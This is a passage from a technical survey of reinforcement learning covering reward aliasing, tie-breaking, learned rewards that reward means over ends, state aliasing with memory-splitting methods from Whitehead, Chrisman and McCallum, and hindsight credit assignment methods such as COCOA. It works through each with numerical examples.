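The first remedy is to stop breaking ties at random. When the agent always chose the lower-numbered of two tied actions, it ended with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. Most of this benefit came from breaking ties consistently. The rule also favoured going to B, the lower-numbered action at A, but the opposite rule, which favours C, still prevented 1,385 failures.

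Neither rule removed the problem. As the agent learns, its estimates change, and so does the action that looks best at B, which mixes the two vectors again. In a further test, lowering the first component of one of the tied returns by 0.0001 was enough for the agent to find the best policy in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking. The change barely affected the value of any policy, but it gave the agent a reason to settle on one action at B.

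That repair is not available when the randomness comes from the environment, as in the first problem. For that case, Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing the whole distribution of vector returns instead of the average. An agent that has recorded that it gets (7, −1, −5) half the time and (7, −5, −1) half the time can compute an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9. They also suggest a method by Cai and colleagues, which uses the change in utility after each step as the reward. The agent then learns an ordinary scalar value, so interference cannot occur. But it loses the ability to rescore policies when preferences change, and the explanations that separate components make possible.

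Nonlinear utilities are also sensitive to a common error in value learning, overestimating every value. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the ranking of policies under a linear weighting, but it can under a threshold rule. In the submarine problem, if the user wants the most treasure among policies with a time score of at least −13, a policy with a treasure score of 18.5 and a time score of −14 fails the threshold and ranks eighth. Adding 2.5 to every score raises its time score to −11.5, and it then ranks first.

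Vamplew and colleagues chose these toy problems to isolate the effect. They expect the effect to be worse in agents with neural networks, where the action that looks best changes very often during training, but they did not test this.

### One value estimate for each part of the reward

A designer can also split a scalar reward into parts to make learning easier while keeping the same goal. The agent learns a separate value for each part, then adds the values to choose an action. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which splitting a main reward into several related ones helped an agent learn.

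The best-known design of this kind is the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which Harm van Seijen and colleagues published in 2017. It is a neural network with one output, or head, for each part of the reward. They used it on a fruit-collecting task and on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, where they reported above-human performance.

Separate rewards can help because the value of each may depend on only a little of the state. Suppose ten fruits lie on a grid of 100 squares. The full state is the agent's square and which fruits are left, or 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 combinations. The value of a single fruit depends only on the agent's square and whether that fruit is still there, which gives 200 combinations, or 2,000 for all ten fruits. In the key task, a separate value for the treasure would also avoid the noise from the apples.

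The problem comes from adding values that are based on different behaviour. If each head learns by ordinary Q-learning, it predicts the return from an action if the agent then does whatever is best for that head's part of the reward. For example, suppose an agent is at a junction with a fruit one step away in each of three directions, it can also stay where it is, and γ = 0.9. If it moves to one fruit, that head predicts 1. The other two fruits are then two steps away, back through the junction, so their heads each predict 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.62. If the agent stays for one step, each head predicts 0.9, the value of fetching its own fruit on the next step, for a total of 2.7. So the agent stays, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it stays forever and collects nothing.

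The heads' predictions cannot all come true, because the agent can go in only one direction at a time. The actual value of collecting the three fruits in turn is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.47. One solution is for every head to learn the value of the policy the agent actually follows. Their values then add up to the correct total, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But each head's value then depends on what the agent does about the other parts of the reward, so it may depend on more of the state, which loses some of the saving.

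The designer also has to choose the parts of the reward. If two outcomes fall in the same part and pay the same reward, no head learns to separate them. Since the agent adds the heads' outputs before it acts, the design cannot express any goal that the original scalar could not. Adding separate scores causes other problems in language-model training, which a later section covers.

### When a learned reward mixes means with ends

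Designers often ask people to compare examples of behaviour and train a model to predict a reward from the answers, instead of writing the reward themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines one way this goes wrong. People tend to favour states that lead to something good, so the model can learn to reward the means as well as the end.

The paper's example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state.

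With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst is to stay in the intermediate state and earn −1 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it pays +5 in the intermediate state. Under the learned reward, an agent that keeps making the trip earns (5 + 100)/102 ≈ 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. Maximising the learned reward therefore produces the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 0.99 in the intermediate state has the same effect, although the goal still pays 100.

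The error can also be small in the sense that the learned reward mixes only a little value into the true reward. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Relative to the common state, its value is about 97 and the goal's is about 99. If the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, the intermediate state's learned reward is about 1.9 higher than the common state's, which is enough to make the agent stop there. The paper proves that however small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy under the learned reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

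A standard method of learning rewards produces mixtures like this. It assumes that a person comparing two short clips adds up the rewards within each one. In the paper's model, the person also counts the value of the state in which each clip ends. If every clip is a single step and the method has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

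Something similar happened in an earlier experiment, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to the key. Reaching the goal would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more rewards.

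The proof covers only the three-state example, so it is less clear how far the result extends. The paper notes that its exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards. According to the paper, problems are likely when the agent can reach the best states only rarely but can return freely to a useful intermediate state. The agent has less to gain from stopping when the intermediate state is hard to revisit.

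Some rewards for progress don't have this effect. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues, which the paper discusses, uses the advantage as the reward. The best action in each state then earns 0 and any other action earns a negative reward, so the agent loses reward at every step it stands on the ladder, and the best policy stays the same. In their experiments, though, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

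## State aliasing: different situations the agent cannot tell apart

State aliasing, where different states give the agent the same observation, is most obviously harmful when those states call for different actions. McCallum, in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, uses a maze shaped like the letter M. The agent senses only which of the four squares around it are walls, so three squares, one in each leg of the M, look the same. The goal is in the middle leg, so the agent should go south from the square in that leg and north from the other two. An agent that acts only on its current observation has to treat all three alike.

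### A corridor with two squares that look alike

Whitehead and Ballard show that merging states can also do harm when the same action is right in all of them. Their example is a corridor of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with a goal to the right of square 6. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5,000 and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.8, each step further from the goal reduces a square's value by a fifth. The best policy is always to move right.

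Now suppose squares 2 and 5 look the same, so the agent stores one value, m, for both. If it always moves right and visits them equally often, temporal-difference learning sets m to the average of what follows:

m = ½ (0.8 × value of square 3 + 0.8 × 5,000)

Square 3 is two steps to the left of square 5, so its learned value is 0.8² × m = 0.64m. Substituting this gives m = 0.256m + 2,000, or m ≈ 2,688.

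| Square | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,311 | 1,720 |
| 1 | 1,638 | 2,151 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,688 |
| 3 | 2,560 | 1,720 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 2,151 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 2,688 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Five of the seven squares look unique, but four of those five now have the wrong value, because each gets its value from the square to its right. Square 2 is also a false peak. From square 3, the agent moves left to square 2 because its learned value is 2,688, while the square on the right has a learned value of 2,151. From square 2, the agent moves right, back to square 3.

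This loop gives no reward, so m falls. Once m drops below the value of square 4, the agent goes right at square 3 again and reaches square 5 and the goal. That raises m, and the false peak returns. Whitehead and Ballard found that the agent never stops switching between policies, even if it starts with the best one.

A Monte Carlo learner would not make this mistake. The actual return from square 3 is 2,560 if the agent goes right but 1,638 if it first goes left, and a learner that averages complete returns never uses the value m. Complete returns do not help in the M-shaped maze, though, where the agent must respond to the same observation with two different actions.

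### Looking again, or remembering

Whitehead and Ballard's own remedy is for the agent to look around. Their agent stacks blocks and describes the pile in 20 bits, most of them about the two blocks it is attending to. After each move it shifts its attention four times and collects the resulting descriptions. It acts on whichever description has the highest action value. If that value was higher than the reward plus the discounted value of what came next, the agent resets it to 0.

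This removes bad descriptions because the average of different values is always higher than the lowest of them. In a deterministic world, a description that merges states of different value will therefore eventually overestimate one of them. However, the method needs at least one description that separates each state from the others, and the corridor has none for squares 2 and 5.

The agent could instead remember its previous observation. Square 2 is next to squares 1 and 3, and square 5 is next to squares 4 and 6, so one remembered observation is enough to tell squares 2 and 5 apart. The simplest form of memory keeps a fixed number of recent observations and treats each sequence as a separate state. But with 12 possible observations, a memory of five steps gives 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences. McCallum points out that a fixed length is also wasteful because an agent usually needs more memory in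 some places than in others. Two methods from the early 1990s therefore start with little memory and add more only where a statistical test indicates a need for it, though their tests measure different things.

### Splitting a state when history predicts observations

Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that can see only forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. In Chrisman's perceptual distinctions approach, the robot learns a model of the world that includes states it cannot see, and keeps a probability b(s) for each of them. After action a and observation o, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

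b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to the charger being behind it. It then detects a hum, which it would detect 90% of the time if the charger were there and 30% of the time if it were not. Multiplying each rate by 50% gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the probability that the charger is there rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

The robot also has to discover how many hidden states it needs. It does this in four steps:

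1. It acts for a while and records its actions and observations.
2. It adjusts the probabilities in its model to fit the record.
3. For each state in the model, it compares what happened next in groups of visits with different histories.
4. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, it splits the state into copies and fits the model again.

McCallum reports that Chrisman's method makes this comparison with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a table of counts is from what it would be if history made no difference. Suppose an agent enters a grey corridor from either a red room or a blue room and finds an apple or a pear at the far end. In 50 visits from each room, it finds 40 apples and 10 pears after red, and 10 apples and 40 pears after blue. If the room made no difference, each count would be about 25. The chi-squared statistic is 4 × 15²/25 = 36, far above the usual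 threshold of 3.84, so the agent splits the corridor into "corridor after red" and "corridor after blue".

### Splitting a state when history predicts return

Chrisman conjectured that an agent could not restrict itself to the memory distinctions that affect its return. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, answered with a method that uses the same sort of model as Chrisman's but splits a state only when the split helps to predict the return ("utile" means useful).

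The agent starts with one state for each observation. It acts for a fixed number of steps and refits its model, as in Chrisman's method. It then works out the return that followed each step, using the rewards it actually received, because the learned value of a merged state may be a meaningless average. For each state, it groups these returns by the state it came from and the action it took next. It calculates a confidence interval for the average of each group:

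average ± t × s/√n

Here n is the number of returns in the group, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier of about 2 for 95% confidence. If two intervals for the same action do not overlap, the agent splits the state, groups the arrivals that belong together, and assigns each group to its own copy. It can merge the copies later if the difference disappears.

Comparing groups is necessary because a high variance alone does not show that memory would help. A door that pays 0 or 2 on a coin toss has a variable return, but no record of the past will predict it. (An agent in a deterministic world can use variance alone, as the one that sorts camera images into classes does.)

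In the fruit corridor, the result depends on what the fruit pays:

| What the agent compares | After red | After blue | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of apples | 80% | 20% | Yes |
| Average return if both fruits pay 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Average return if a pear pays 3 | 1.4 ± 0.23 | 2.6 ± 0.23 | Yes |

With equal rewards, every return is exactly 1, so more visits would not change the result. Neither would a test that compares whole distributions instead of averages, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test McCallum used in a later algorithm. Because the apple and the pear give the same reward, the agent keeps treating two different situations as one, so reward aliasing leads to state aliasing here.

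In the M-shaped maze, McCallum's method learned the best policy in five trials. Its final model had two states for the three squares that look alike, one for the middle leg and one for both outer legs. The agent needs to go north in both outer legs, so they can share a state. The method also found the best policy when McCallum made some of the agent's observations and actions random.

McCallum's test separates states that differ in value even if they need the same action. In a simplified version of one of his examples, an agent chooses between two paths that lead to junctions that look the same. The short path gives a reward of −1 and leads to a junction worth 6, while the long path gives −2 and leads to a junction worth 10. The agent should turn right at both junctions, so it can follow the best policy without telling them apart. But it can't learn that policy, because it gives both junctions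 the same value, say 8, and so prefers the short path (8 − 1 = 7 against 8 − 2 = 6), although the long one is worth more (8 against 5). McCallum proved in this way that the distinctions an agent needs to carry out the best policy may not be enough to learn it. He had no proof that the distinctions made by his own test are always enough.

### When each test is the better choice

Testing returns is efficient when the agent can see many things irrelevant to its task. Suppose it passes ten lamps, each on or off, and later sees them again. To predict what it will see the second time, it has to remember which of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns it saw the first time. If the lamps never affect the reward, McCallum's agent doesn't remember the pattern. He argues that the difficulty of learning should depend on the difficulty of the task, not on the complexity of everything the agent can perceive.

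The disadvantage appears when the rewards change. Suppose both fruits give a reward of 1 for a long time, and then pears start to give 3. McCallum's agent has one state for the corridor, and the value of that state settles near 2 if the agent arrives from both rooms equally often. The agent therefore has no basis for preferring the blue room until it has enough new returns to split the corridor, which takes about a dozen visits from each room. Chrisman's agent already has two states for the corridor and only has to update their values.

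Both tests work only if the agent keeps visiting the merged situations. Whitehead and Ballard ran into this problem when they tried to detect merged states by the variance of their returns. As the agent settled on a policy, it visited some of the merged states much less often than others, so even a badly mixed state could have a low measured variance.

McCallum's test can also miss a distinction that affects the return. Suppose an agent passes a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green, walks through an empty corridor, passes a second such lamp, and reaches a door. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 if the lamps had the same colour and 0 otherwise, while walking past it gives 0.4. Without memory, the agent does best by opening the door every time, which averages 0.5. If it remembered both lamps, it could open the door only when they matched and average 0.7.

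In the empty corridor, the average return is the same whether the first lamp was red or green, and at the door it is the same after either colour of the second lamp. At the second lamp, the agent has no different histories to compare because it always arrives from the empty corridor. So the agent never makes the first split, and without it the second never becomes useful. McCallum acknowledges this limit for events that predict reward only in combination. Testing observations step by step instead would not help, because the first lamp does not predict the second, and the second does not predict whether the door will give a reward.

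McCallum's Nearest Sequence Memory avoids the problem by storing the agent's whole history. To estimate an action's value, the agent finds the past occasions when it took that action and the preceding actions, observations and rewards match its recent ones for the most steps. It averages the values stored for those occasions. At the door, the longest matches go back past both lamps, so they come from episodes in which both lamps had the same colours as now.

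It learned in roughly a tenth as many steps as Chrisman's method, McCallum's own earlier one and a recurrent neural network, on tasks chosen by the designers of those methods. But it did not always find the best policy, and it cannot ignore irrelevant details. With ten irrelevant lamps between the second relevant lamp and the door, only about one past episode in 1,024 would match far enough back to be useful.

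### Memory in neural networks

A neural network can have a memory without an explicit list of states. A recurrent network stores a vector and updates it at each step from the old vector and the new observation. A transformer keeps a window of recent observations and learns how much weight to give each one. Training either network on reward alone has an effect similar to using a statistical test to decide what to remember.

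Take the fruit corridor again, and let c be +1 after the red room and −1 after the blue room. Suppose the network predicts the return G as b + wc, where b is the average return and w is how much the prediction depends on the room. Training adjusts w to reduce the average squared error. If w starts at 0, the slope of that error is

−2 E[Gc],

where E is the average over episodes. If both fruits pay 1, E[Gc] = ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, so the slope is 0 and the network has no reason to start using the room. If a pear pays 3, E[Gc] = ½ × 1.4 − ½ × 2.6 = −0.6, and training moves w to −0.6, which gives the correct predictions of 1.4 and 2.6.

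Suppose the network also has to predict whether the fruit will be an apple. If an apple scores 1 and a pear scores 0, the score times c averages ½ × 0.8 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.3, whatever reward each fruit gives. Training on this prediction therefore encourages the network to remember the room even while the rewards are equal. Researchers call an extra prediction like this an auxiliary task.

Even when the slope is zero, the network's random starting weights may preserve some trace of the room, but training on reward does not protect that trace if the network could use the space for something else. In a transformer, the observation of the room stays available while it is in the window. If the pear's reward changes, the transformer only has to learn to use that observation, whereas a recurrent network may have to learn to store it first.

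The two-lamp problem is also less of an obstacle for a network than for McCallum's test. If each lamp's colour is coded as +1 or −1, the reward for opening the door is uncorrelated with either colour but strongly correlated with their product. A network with random starting weights usually contains some units that respond slightly to the product, and training can strengthen that response. This becomes harder as more events have to be combined.

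An auxiliary task does not guarantee that the network will store the right information. If the task is to reconstruct a 64 × 64 pixel camera image, a lamp that covers four pixels is only about 0.1% of it. The network can do well on the task without storing anything about the lamp, and may use most of its memory on the walls. Encoders that merge distinguishable observations cause the same problem before memory is involved.

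An auxiliary task does not make the agent look in the right place either. Hung and colleagues' memory agent also learns to reconstruct its observations, but this did not lead it to look for the coloured square when the apples gave large rewards. Reconstruction can preserve the colour of a square the agent has already seen, but the agent has to learn from later rewards that the square was worth looking for.

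### When the same observation pays different rewards

In the reverse problem, the agent sees the same thing but gets a different reward depending on what it did earlier. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for entering an office with coffee and 0 for entering without it, and its sensors report only its position. The reward machine for this task is an automaton with two states, "no coffee" and "coffee". Visiting the coffee machine switches it to "coffee", and entering the office in that state gives a reward of 1 and switches it back. The robot learns a value for each pair of position and automaton state, so a building with 100 squares needs 200 values. McCallum describes an earlier method of this kind by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, which starts from a reward written as formulas about past events and adds enough information to the state that the reward depends only on the present. The search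 for those additions can grow exponentially with the size of the formulas. In both approaches, the designer decides in advance which past events matter. If the designer lets tea switch the automaton to "coffee" as well, the robot gets the same reward for either drink, and the automaton does not record which one the robot delivered.

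## Assigning credit when two outcomes pay the same

An agent that remembers taking the key still has to work out that the key led to the treasure and made no difference to the apples. REINFORCE credits every earlier action with every later reward and relies on many episodes to cancel the errors. Hindsight methods instead estimate how much each earlier action changed the chance of getting each reward. To do that, they have to identify what the agent was rewarded for, which can be difficult when two outcomes give the same reward.

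### Working backwards from an outcome

A value function predicts what will follow from an action. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) instead proposed a method that starts from an outcome that has already happened and estimates how relevant an earlier action was to it.

Suppose the agent takes the key 10% of the time. If it reaches the treasure, it must have taken the key, so the probability in hindsight that it took the key is 100%. Dividing 100% by 10% gives a hindsight ratio of 10. By Bayes' rule, the agent is therefore 10 times as likely to reach the treasure when it takes the key as when it follows its usual policy. If the agent finds an apple, the probability that it took the key is still 10%, so the ratio is 1 and taking the key gets no credit for the apple.

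The agent learns these probabilities with a hindsight model, h(a | s, u), which predicts the action it took in state s from an outcome u that it saw later. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this turns credit assignment into supervised learning, since the recorded episodes supply the correct answers. The procedure has four steps:

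1. The agent plays an episode and records its states, actions and rewards.
2. It pairs each step with every later outcome in the same episode.
3. For each pair, the hindsight model predicts the earlier action, and training raises the probability it gives to the action the agent really took.
4. The agent divides the model's probability by the policy's probability, and weights the later reward by the result.

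The ratio is hard to learn for two reasons. First, it depends on the policy. If the agent takes the key 50% of the time, the ratio for the treasure is 2, but at 90% it is only 1.11, so a ratio learned from an older policy's episodes is wrong for the current policy. Second, dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If the policy picks an action 1% of the time and the model wrongly predicts 3%, the estimated ratio is 3 when it should be 1. *Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) introduces a more stable way to estimate the ratio.

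Harutyunyan and colleagues tried two kinds of outcome, the later state and the whole return, according to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The return mixes luck with skill, which the next section covers. When the outcome is a state, the method uses a separate model to predict immediate rewards, because pairing a state with itself would measure how an action affects the chance of coming back to that state, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains.

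### Contribution coefficients

Meulemans and colleagues generalised the method so that u can be any label for a rewarded outcome, and named the result Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA. Its central quantity is the contribution coefficient:

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

This is the hindsight ratio minus one, which is the relative change in how often the agent can expect to meet u later if it takes action a instead of following its policy. A coefficient of +1 means the action doubles the expected number of occurrences, 0 means it makes no difference, and −1 means it rules the outcome out.

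For a decision in state s, let a₀ be the action the agent took, r₀ the reward that came at once, and r₁, r₂, … the later rewards with labels u₁, u₂, …. The decision then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇θ log π(a₀ | s) r₀ + Σₐ ∇θ π(a | s) Σₖ w(s, a, uₖ) rₖ

The first term is ordinary REINFORCE, applied only to the immediate reward. The second term sums over all the actions available in s, including those the agent did not take. It multiplies each later reward by a coefficient, which is zero if the decision could not affect that reward. An outcome with a reward of 0 also drops out, whatever its coefficient, so the many ties at zero in most tasks do not affect this estimate.

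Meulemans and colleagues compared three kinds of label. The first is the later state, as in the original method. The second is the reward itself, used in a version called COCOA-reward. The third is an outcome feature, a learned description of the rewarding object, used in COCOA-feature.

Any of these labels gives the right gradient on average, provided that the coefficients are exact and the label is "fully predictive" of the reward. This condition means that once the label is known, the earlier state, the earlier action and the delay carry no further information about the reward:

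p(Rₖ = r | s, a, Uₖ = u) = p(R = r | U = u)

A label that merges outcomes with different rewards can fail this test. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time, gets one apple worth 1 either way, and gets a treasure worth 3 only if it took the key. If both objects have the label "item", the agent gets two items with the key and one without, so the coefficient for taking the key is 2/1.5 − 1 = 1/3. With the policy from the first section, in which a single parameter θ sets the probability of taking the key, the estimated gradient averages 0.42. The true gradient is 0.75. The estimate is too low because the shared label shifts some of the treasure's credit to the apple.

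Merging outcomes with equal rewards does not cause this error, because only their combined number affects the expected return, as the second section showed. Equal rewards therefore introduce no bias as long as the coefficients are exact.

### Three labels for the same game

In one version of the key game, the agent takes the key half the time, the key always leads to the treasure, and the agent gets N apples whether or not it takes the key. The treasure gives a reward of +1, as does each apple.

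If the labels name the object, the agent can expect one treasure with the key and half a treasure on average, so the coefficient for taking the key is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1. It can expect N apples either way, so the coefficient for apples is 0. If the label is the reward, the treasure and the apples are all "+1". The agent can expect N + 1 of these with the key and N + ½ on average, so the coefficient is

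(N + 1)/(N + ½) − 1 = 1/(2N + 1)

That is 1/7 for three apples and about 0.01 for fifty.

If the label is the full state, apples collected with and without the key count as different outcomes. The coefficient for taking the key is then +1 for an apple collected with the key and −1 for one collected without it.

The agent picks its two actions equally often, so each reward pushes θ by half the reward times the coefficient for taking the key. With three apples, the pushes are as follows.

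| Label | Coefficient for an apple | Coefficient for the treasure | Push when the key is taken | Push when it is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | +1 with the key, −1 without | +1 | +2 | −1.5 |
| Object | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Reward | 1/7 | 1/7 | +0.29 | +0.21 |

Every row averages +0.25, the true gradient. But the state label's estimate points in the wrong direction in half of all episodes, while the reward label's estimate is nearly the same every time. The reward label's estimate is this consistent because each apple receives some credit that belongs to the treasure. In an episode without the treasure, the three apples therefore push the agent towards the key almost as much as the three apples and the treasure together do in an episode with it.

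The ranking is the same in the first section's version of the game, which has ten spots for apples. The state label has the same variance as REINFORCE, about 8.2, compared with 0.0625 for the object label and about 0.006 for the reward label.

### Why a detailed label adds variance

The state label matched REINFORCE exactly, and Meulemans and colleagues proved that this happens whenever every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The later state is then enough to identify every action the agent took, so in hindsight the chosen action has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. With those values, the sum over actions in the COCOA formula reduces to ∇θ log π(a₀ | s) times the later reward, which is the REINFORCE rule.

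Real tasks often come close to this, because two camera images are rarely identical and a robot arm hardly ever returns to exactly the same position. An agent with a memory is especially prone to the problem, because its internal state summarises its past actions. The agent needs this memory to act well, as the previous section explained, but the same detail is harmful in a label used to assign credit, because it makes every past action look essential.

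Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a musician who plays the violin and the keyboard. A small shift of a finger changes the pitch on a violin but not on a keyboard, as long as the finger hits the right key. A label that includes the finger's exact position gives the movement a large contribution in both cases.

Their theorem about extra detail, from the second section, puts the labels in order. For one decision, one reward and exact coefficients,

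Var(reward label) ≤ Var(feature label) ≤ Var(state label) ≤ Var(REINFORCE)

The proof compares each estimate in the sequence with the next. The estimate that uses the coarser label is the average of the estimate that uses the finer label, taken over the details that the coarser label leaves out. Averaging keeps the mean and removes the variance due to those details. The sequence stops at the reward because a label with less information than the reward is not fully predictive, so the estimate can be biased.

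To test the ordering in tasks with more than one decision and reward, they built small decision trees with six actions, a depth of four and rewards from −2 to +2, and computed the coefficients exactly. When different actions never led to the same state, the state label had as much variance as REINFORCE, and its variance fell as more branches shared states. When they split each reward value into increasingly many labels, the variance rose from that of the reward label towards that of the state label.

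The ordering does not hold in every task with several rewards. Suppose the key game has a 10% chance of giving a hundred apples and otherwise gives none. With the object label, apples still have no effect, and the variance stays at 0.0625. With the reward label, each apple has a coefficient of only 1/21, but a hundred apples together have a large effect, and the variance is about 0.51, about eight times as high. Lumping apples and treasure together reduces variance only if the number of apples is fairly steady.

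Rewards can also be too detailed to work well as labels. If holding the key slowed the agent slightly, so that apples gave a reward of 0.999 with the key and 1 without it, the reward label would show whether the agent took the key. The apple rewards would then count fully as credit or blame for that choice, as they do with the state label. Meulemans and colleagues expect this in tasks with continuous rewards, where almost every state may give a slightly different reward. They suggest rounding rewards into bins when labelling outcomes, so that similar rewards share a label. This reduces the variance but adds some bias, since the label no longer determines the exact reward.

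### When the agent has to learn the coefficients

The theorem assumes exact coefficients, but a real agent has to learn them, and a shared label makes that harder.

With fifty apples and a shared label, the correct hindsight probability that the agent took the key is 51/101, or about 50.5%. The policy's probability of taking it is 50%, so the key's credit depends entirely on that half-point difference. If the hindsight model outputs 50%, the key gets no credit, and if it outputs 49.5%, the key gets negative credit and the agent learns to leave it behind.

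Getting this right also barely reduces the model's training penalty, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct action. A model that always predicts 50% has an average penalty of 0.693. With a shared label, the best possible model reduces this by only 0.00005. With separate labels, the model can learn that the treasure always means the agent took the key, which reduces the average penalty by about 0.007, or 140 times as much.

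Even with separate labels, if the model output 49.5% for apples, fifty apples would together cancel the treasure's effect on the key's credit. But the correct output for apples is exactly the policy's own probability, which the model can easily learn if it receives that probability as an input. Meulemans and colleagues found that a plain network did poorly as a hindsight model, and got good results by feeding in the policy's outputs and letting the network adjust them. Ramesh and colleagues use a similar design, with a learned gate that can fall back on the policy. That fallback is right for every apple when the labels are separate, so the model only has to learn the treasure, which is a large, obvious exception. If the rewards share a label, the fallback is slightly wrong for all of them, and that small error hides the key's entire contribution.

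The theorem and the case for features are compatible, because a small bias in a learned model can outweigh the reduction in variance from a shared label.

Meulemans and colleagues tested how much error the method can tolerate by multiplying the outputs of exact models by random factors. COCOA-reward was about as sensitive to these errors as a method that uses learned action values. Over a wide range of errors, COCOA-reward's gradient estimates stayed more accurate than those made with the state label or by REINFORCE with the state's value subtracted. They did not report the same test for tied rewards.

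### The key task with a hundred steps

The main experiment uses the one-dimensional track from the first section. The agent moves forward one step at a time whatever it does, and must reach left or right, whichever is correct, to get each apple. On a track of length 100, the treasure gives a reward of 0.04, and each apple gives 0.02 or 0.18 at random. If there is an apple at nearly every step, the total reward from apples has a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is twenty times the reward from the treasure.

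When Meulemans and colleagues supplied exact coefficients, COCOA-reward learned to take the key almost immediately, like the agent with exact action values in the first section. Agents using the state label or REINFORCE did not learn to take the key consistently in the episodes available. When neural networks learned the coefficients, COCOA-reward and COCOA-feature both needed fewer episodes than all the alternatives, including learned action values and a recent method that reduces noise by subtracting predictions about the rest of the episode.

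They also varied the length of the track from 20 to 100. As the track got longer, the share of treasures collected fell for every other method but stayed fairly stable for COCOA. A longer track adds apples, which makes the total return harder to predict but doesn't make it harder to learn that the key has no effect on apples.

A second task tests whether the method can keep several problems apart when their rewards are interleaved. The agent visits rooms that belong to five contexts. In some rooms, it chooses between two objects, only one of which is right for that context. It receives the reward for a correct choice only when it later reaches an answer room for the same context, and by then it may have made choices in other contexts. The size of the reward depends on the context, so the reward can serve as a label for the choice behind it. Both COCOA versions made a larger share of correct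 choices than the alternatives. COCOA-reward's coefficients linked choices mainly to rewards from the same context, while the coefficients learned with the state label mixed the contexts together.

These comparisons have some statistical support. In the key task, Meulemans and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds, after choosing its settings with 30 other seeds. They used only five seeds in the second task. They report performance as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

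### The key task with tied rewards

To test reward aliasing directly, Meulemans and colleagues changed the treasure's reward to match one of the two apple rewards. They note that this made the treasure's reward smaller, so the shared value must have been 0.02. About half the apples give that reward. If the agent collects most of the apples on the track, it gets around fifty of them, and the key's coefficient for the shared label is close to the 0.01 in the worked example.

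Every method did slightly worse than before because the treasure was smaller relative to the noise. COCOA-reward's performance dropped noticeably more, while COCOA-feature still performed well. This result too appears only as a curve for a single track length, with no number for how much COCOA-reward's performance dropped.

The features came from a network that learned to predict the reward from the state and action. Before the main training, the agent collected 30 batches of episodes with a random policy, and the network trained on them for 20,000 steps. A penalty on its weights pushed it to ignore anything that did not help predict the reward. The researchers then froze the network and turned the inputs it had kept into a list of zeros and ones, which served as the label.

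The network had two advantages in this task. Its input already had separate entries for an apple on the left, an apple on the right and the treasure, so it did not have to learn to recognise them from images. Apples also paid the same as the treasure only some of the time. The state does not show whether an apple will pay 0.02 or 0.18, so the best prediction for an apple is the average, 0.10, while the best prediction for the treasure is 0.02. A network therefore has to separate them to predict rewards well. The experiment shows that object labels help when rewards coincide, but not that reward prediction would produce such labels if apples always paid the same as the treasure. The section after next discusses that problem.

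A simpler repair for COCOA-reward is to change the treasure's reward from 0.02 to 0.021, which would make its label unique and return its coefficient to +1. But the designer would have to know which outcomes to separate, and a neural network that takes the reward as an input might produce nearly the same output for 0.02 and 0.021.

### Noise in the immediate reward

Several more hindsight methods appeared in 2026. Later sections discuss two of them, the method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) and HCAPO, a method for language-model agents described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). Ramesh and colleagues found a flaw in COCOA that is unrelated to ties. COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards and uses REINFORCE for the immediate reward. If the immediate reward is mostly noise, that noise enters the estimate directly, even when the hindsight model is perfect.

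In their 50-step Umbrella task, for example, only the first action matters. At the last step, the agent gets +0.02 if that action matched a signal it could see from the start, and −0.02 if not. At each earlier step, it gets −0.08 or +0.12 at random.

Suppose a single parameter controls the first choice and the agent picks both actions equally often. With exact hindsight, the final reward always pushes the parameter by 0.01 in the right direction. The immediate reward at that step adds a random push with a standard deviation of about 0.05, five times the size of the final reward's push. Later steps add similar noise, because one neural network controls the policy at every step.

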